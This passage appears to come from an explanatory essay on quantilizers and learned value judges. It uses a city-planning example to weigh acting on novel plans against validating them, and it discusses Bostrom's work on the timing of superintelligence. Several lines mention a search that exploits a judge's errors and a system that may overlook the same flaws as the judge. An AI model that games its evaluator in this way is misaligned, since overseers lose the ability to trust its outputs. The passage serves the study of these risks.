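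The judge probably would not have ranked it first. Panels of the time might have approved the segregated plans, and the judge would have learned to do the same. Evaluators would then have measured a small error, because the judge agreed with the panels. But the judge would have been badly wrong about most of the reference by the standard of ideal reflection. Some present practices may look just as bad to later generations, and audits by today's panels would not reveal this.

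Defenders of the limits can reply that familiar plans differ in moral quality, and that the judge can still pick the better ones. In 1900, nearly every country barred women from voting in national elections, but New Zealand had let them vote since 1893. A reference that covered the world's electoral laws would have included that reform, while one based on a single country might not have. If reformed plans make up 5 percent of the reference and the judge ranks them highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 returns only those plans. Evaluators can then make them the new reference and repeat the process.

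The reply is weaker when almost every familiar plan contains the same moral wrong, and weakest when the panels don't recognize it as wrong, because they then approve it in each new round of checks. Progress in such cases depends on people changing their minds through argument, protest and experience. The limit doesn't prevent this or stop a city from adopting a reform its residents have come to support. It only stops the search from imposing an unfamiliar moral view based solely on the judge's evaluation.

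Refusing unfamiliar plans has some value, because many departures from common practice have been mistakes. In the mid-twentieth century, planners demolished whole neighborhoods in the name of progress and replaced them with estates that many residents came to dislike. A judge that no one has checked on unfamiliar plans could favor either improvements or mistakes, and people could not tell from its score which they were getting.

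### When to gamble on a novel plan

A simple calculation shows when refusing a novel plan is a mistake. Suppose the best familiar plan is worth 0.9. A novel plan is worth 10 if the judge is right about it and −L if the judge is wrong, and p is the probability that the judge is right. Adopting the novel plan is the better choice if

10p − L(1 − p) > 0.9, which means p > (L + 0.9)/(L + 10).

The city may also be able to validate the plan first, for example with a trial in one district. Suppose the delay loses 5 percent of the gain, so a good plan is worth 9.5, and the trial always exposes a bad plan, in which case the city keeps the familiar one. At p = 90 percent, validating first is worth 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 8.64.

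| Loss L if the judge is wrong | Confidence needed to act now | Value of acting now at 90% confidence | Value of validating first at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 8.9 | 8.64 |
| 10 | 54.5% | 8.0 | 8.64 |
| 100 | 91.7% | −1.0 | 8.64 |
| 1,000 | 99.1% | −91.0 | 8.64 |

If the possible loss, L, is small, waiting for validation wastes value, and acting is justified even if the judge's reliability is doubtful. At 90 percent confidence, validation becomes the better choice once L exceeds 3.6. A city therefore has good reason to place a strict limit on plans that could ruin it, but little reason to apply that limit to plans it can reverse cheaply.

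The confidence p in this calculation has to apply to the novel plan, not to familiar ones. To be 95 percent confident that at least 99.1 percent of plans of its kind are good, evaluators would have to check about 330 of them and find no failures. If the plan is the only one of its kind, there are no others to check, so p remains a matter of opinion.

Validation is also worth less if it can miss a bad plan. With L = 1,000 and p = 90 percent, a trial that misses one bad plan in ten lowers the value of validating from 8.64 to about −1.4, which is worse than keeping the familiar plan. The trial has to catch at least 92 percent of bad plans to be worth running. With L = 10, the same miss rate lowers the value only to 8.53, which is better than acting at once.

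The loss from delay matters as much as the quality of the trial. With L = 10 and a perfect trial, validation stops being worthwhile once delay takes away more than about 12 percent of the gain. With L = 1,000, validation remains the best choice until the loss reaches 91 percent.

### How long people can afford to wait

The share of the gain lost to delay depends on whose gain counts. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers the largest version of this question, which is how much is lost by delaying the technology that would let humanity settle other star systems. It estimates conservatively that each second of delay prevents more than 10 trillion people from ever living.

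Bostrom concludes that a utilitarian who counts all possible future lives should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the future. A catastrophe that ends humanity or permanently limits its potential loses nearly all of it. Lowering the risk of such a catastrophe by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. At that rate, 200 years of validation would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 0.00002 percentage points.

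According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, later writers typically use the phrase for the loss from failed or flawed expansion, and mostly no longer emphasize delay. With a value judge, a search that exploited the judge's errors could produce a flawed future, and checking the judge would cause the delay.

The answer changes on a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist anyway. People who die of old age during a delay lose the benefits entirely. If a person has 40 years left to enjoy a better city, a two-year wait causes the 5 percent loss in the earlier calculation, and a 40-year wait loses all of the benefit. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of catastrophe against the risk of dying before the benefits arrive.

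*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out that balance for AI that far exceeds human abilities. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since aging will kill everyone now alive unless medicine improves greatly. In its models, accepting even a high probability of catastrophe is often worthwhile for existing people. For many settings, the best strategy is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Bostrom as saying that one could equally claim "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who hold that everyone will die if anyone builds such a system.

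Critics object that the argument in Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out much of what people care about, including their children's lives and the survival of humanity. They also say it gives too little attention to the chance that ordinary medicine will extend lives without superintelligence, in which case people would lose less by waiting. Bostrom had planned to analyze which timing would minimize the risk to humanity as a whole but left this out. The posted version states that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall.

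Both positions leave room for some validation. Under Bostrom's 2026 strategy, people pause after building the system and before relying on it fully, when they can test the actual system. Evaluators can follow a similar order with a judge of city plans by letting the search propose unfamiliar plans early, so that panels can start examining them, and delaying only their adoption. The wait then begins sooner, and its length depends on how quickly people can check plans.

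### Tasks that need only modest gains

The losses from a limit matter less if people use the system only for tasks where a modest improvement on human work is enough. Examples include drawing up a bus timetable, finding errors in a cost estimate and drafting several versions of a zoning code for a council to choose from. Good answers to these tasks resemble answers that people already give, so the reference probably contains them. Cohen and colleagues admit that they have no roadmap to top performance, but that is much less of a drawback for tasks like these.

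Stricter selection also brings diminishing returns if plan quality follows a bell curve and the judge ranks plans correctly. Going from the top 1 percent of reference plans to the top one in a million raises the average gain only from 2.67 to 4.95 standard deviations, while the limit on hidden harm becomes 10,000 times as high. A system that reliably matched the best of a professional's hundred attempts, at low cost and in a few minutes, would already be very useful to most cities.

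This argument fails when value is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few plans are worth far more than all the rest. The novel plan worth 10 in the earlier example was of this kind, and so are new vaccines and scientific discoveries. A thousand slight improvements to familiar work may be worth less than one such breakthrough.

A system held to familiar kinds of work could still help people evaluate unfamiliar plans. It could summarize the evidence on a proposal, look for flaws in it, or find a past project that tested part of it. With this help, panels could check plans faster and notice problems they would otherwise miss, so evaluators could extend the validated region sooner. The panels would first have to test the system on planted flaws, because a system that overlooks the same problems as the judge would only make them more confident in a bad plan.
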